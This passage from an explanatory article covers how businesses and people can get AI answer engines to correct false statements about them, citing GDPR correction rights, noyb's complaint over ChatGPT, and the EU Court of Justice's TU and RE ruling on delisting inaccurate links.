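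The owner can also report the answer itself. Claude has a thumbs-down button, for instance, and Google accepts feedback on its overviews. Companies rarely promise a reply to these reports, and complaints to Google didn't resolve the Munich or Aachen cases.

People have some rights to correction that companies lack. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation that processes personal data must keep it accurate and must normally respond to a correction request within a month. Britain has similar rules, and consumers in California have had a right to correct their data since 2023. The European right covers living individuals, so a limited company can't use it, although a baker who trades under her own name may be able to. Companies have to rely on other laws, such as those on false and damaging statements.

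This right is hard to enforce against a trained model. In April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint because ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could block such answers but couldn't correct the data. Errors are easier to fix in an engine that answers from retrieved pages, because it can stop using the faulty page or store the correction beside it.

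But a request for correction also comes from someone with an interest in the answer. People whom an answer falsely accuses of fraud will ask the engine to remove the claim, and so will many of those it accuses correctly. If 90% of the first group and 45% of the second complain, a complaint only doubles the odds that the accusation is false. The request may also come from someone other than its subject, such as a competitor who falsely reports that Alder Lane has closed.

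The engine should therefore check the request as it would any other claim. Once it has confirmed that the baker sent the request, her word is enough to change her closing time. If she wants a failed hygiene inspection removed, the engine should look up the inspector's record. If she says the report concerns another bakery, it should check the name and address in the report.

The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach in December 2022, in a case that two managers of investment companies brought against Google over articles in its search results (*TU and RE*, C-460/20). A person who wants a search engine to remove a link because the page is inaccurate must provide relevant and sufficient evidence that it is manifestly inaccurate. The person doesn't need a court ruling first, and the search engine doesn't have to investigate on its own. If the person tells the search engine that they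 have started legal proceedings over the claim, the search engine must warn users about the proceedings. The case was about links, but an engine that writes the accusation in its own words has more reason to check it.

In the meantime, the right response again depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Leaving out an unproven accusation for a week usually does users little harm and may spare the accused person serious harm. But leaving out a warning that a shop takes money and sends nothing could let more customers lose money during that week. If credible sources support the warning, the engine should keep it and add that the shop denies it.
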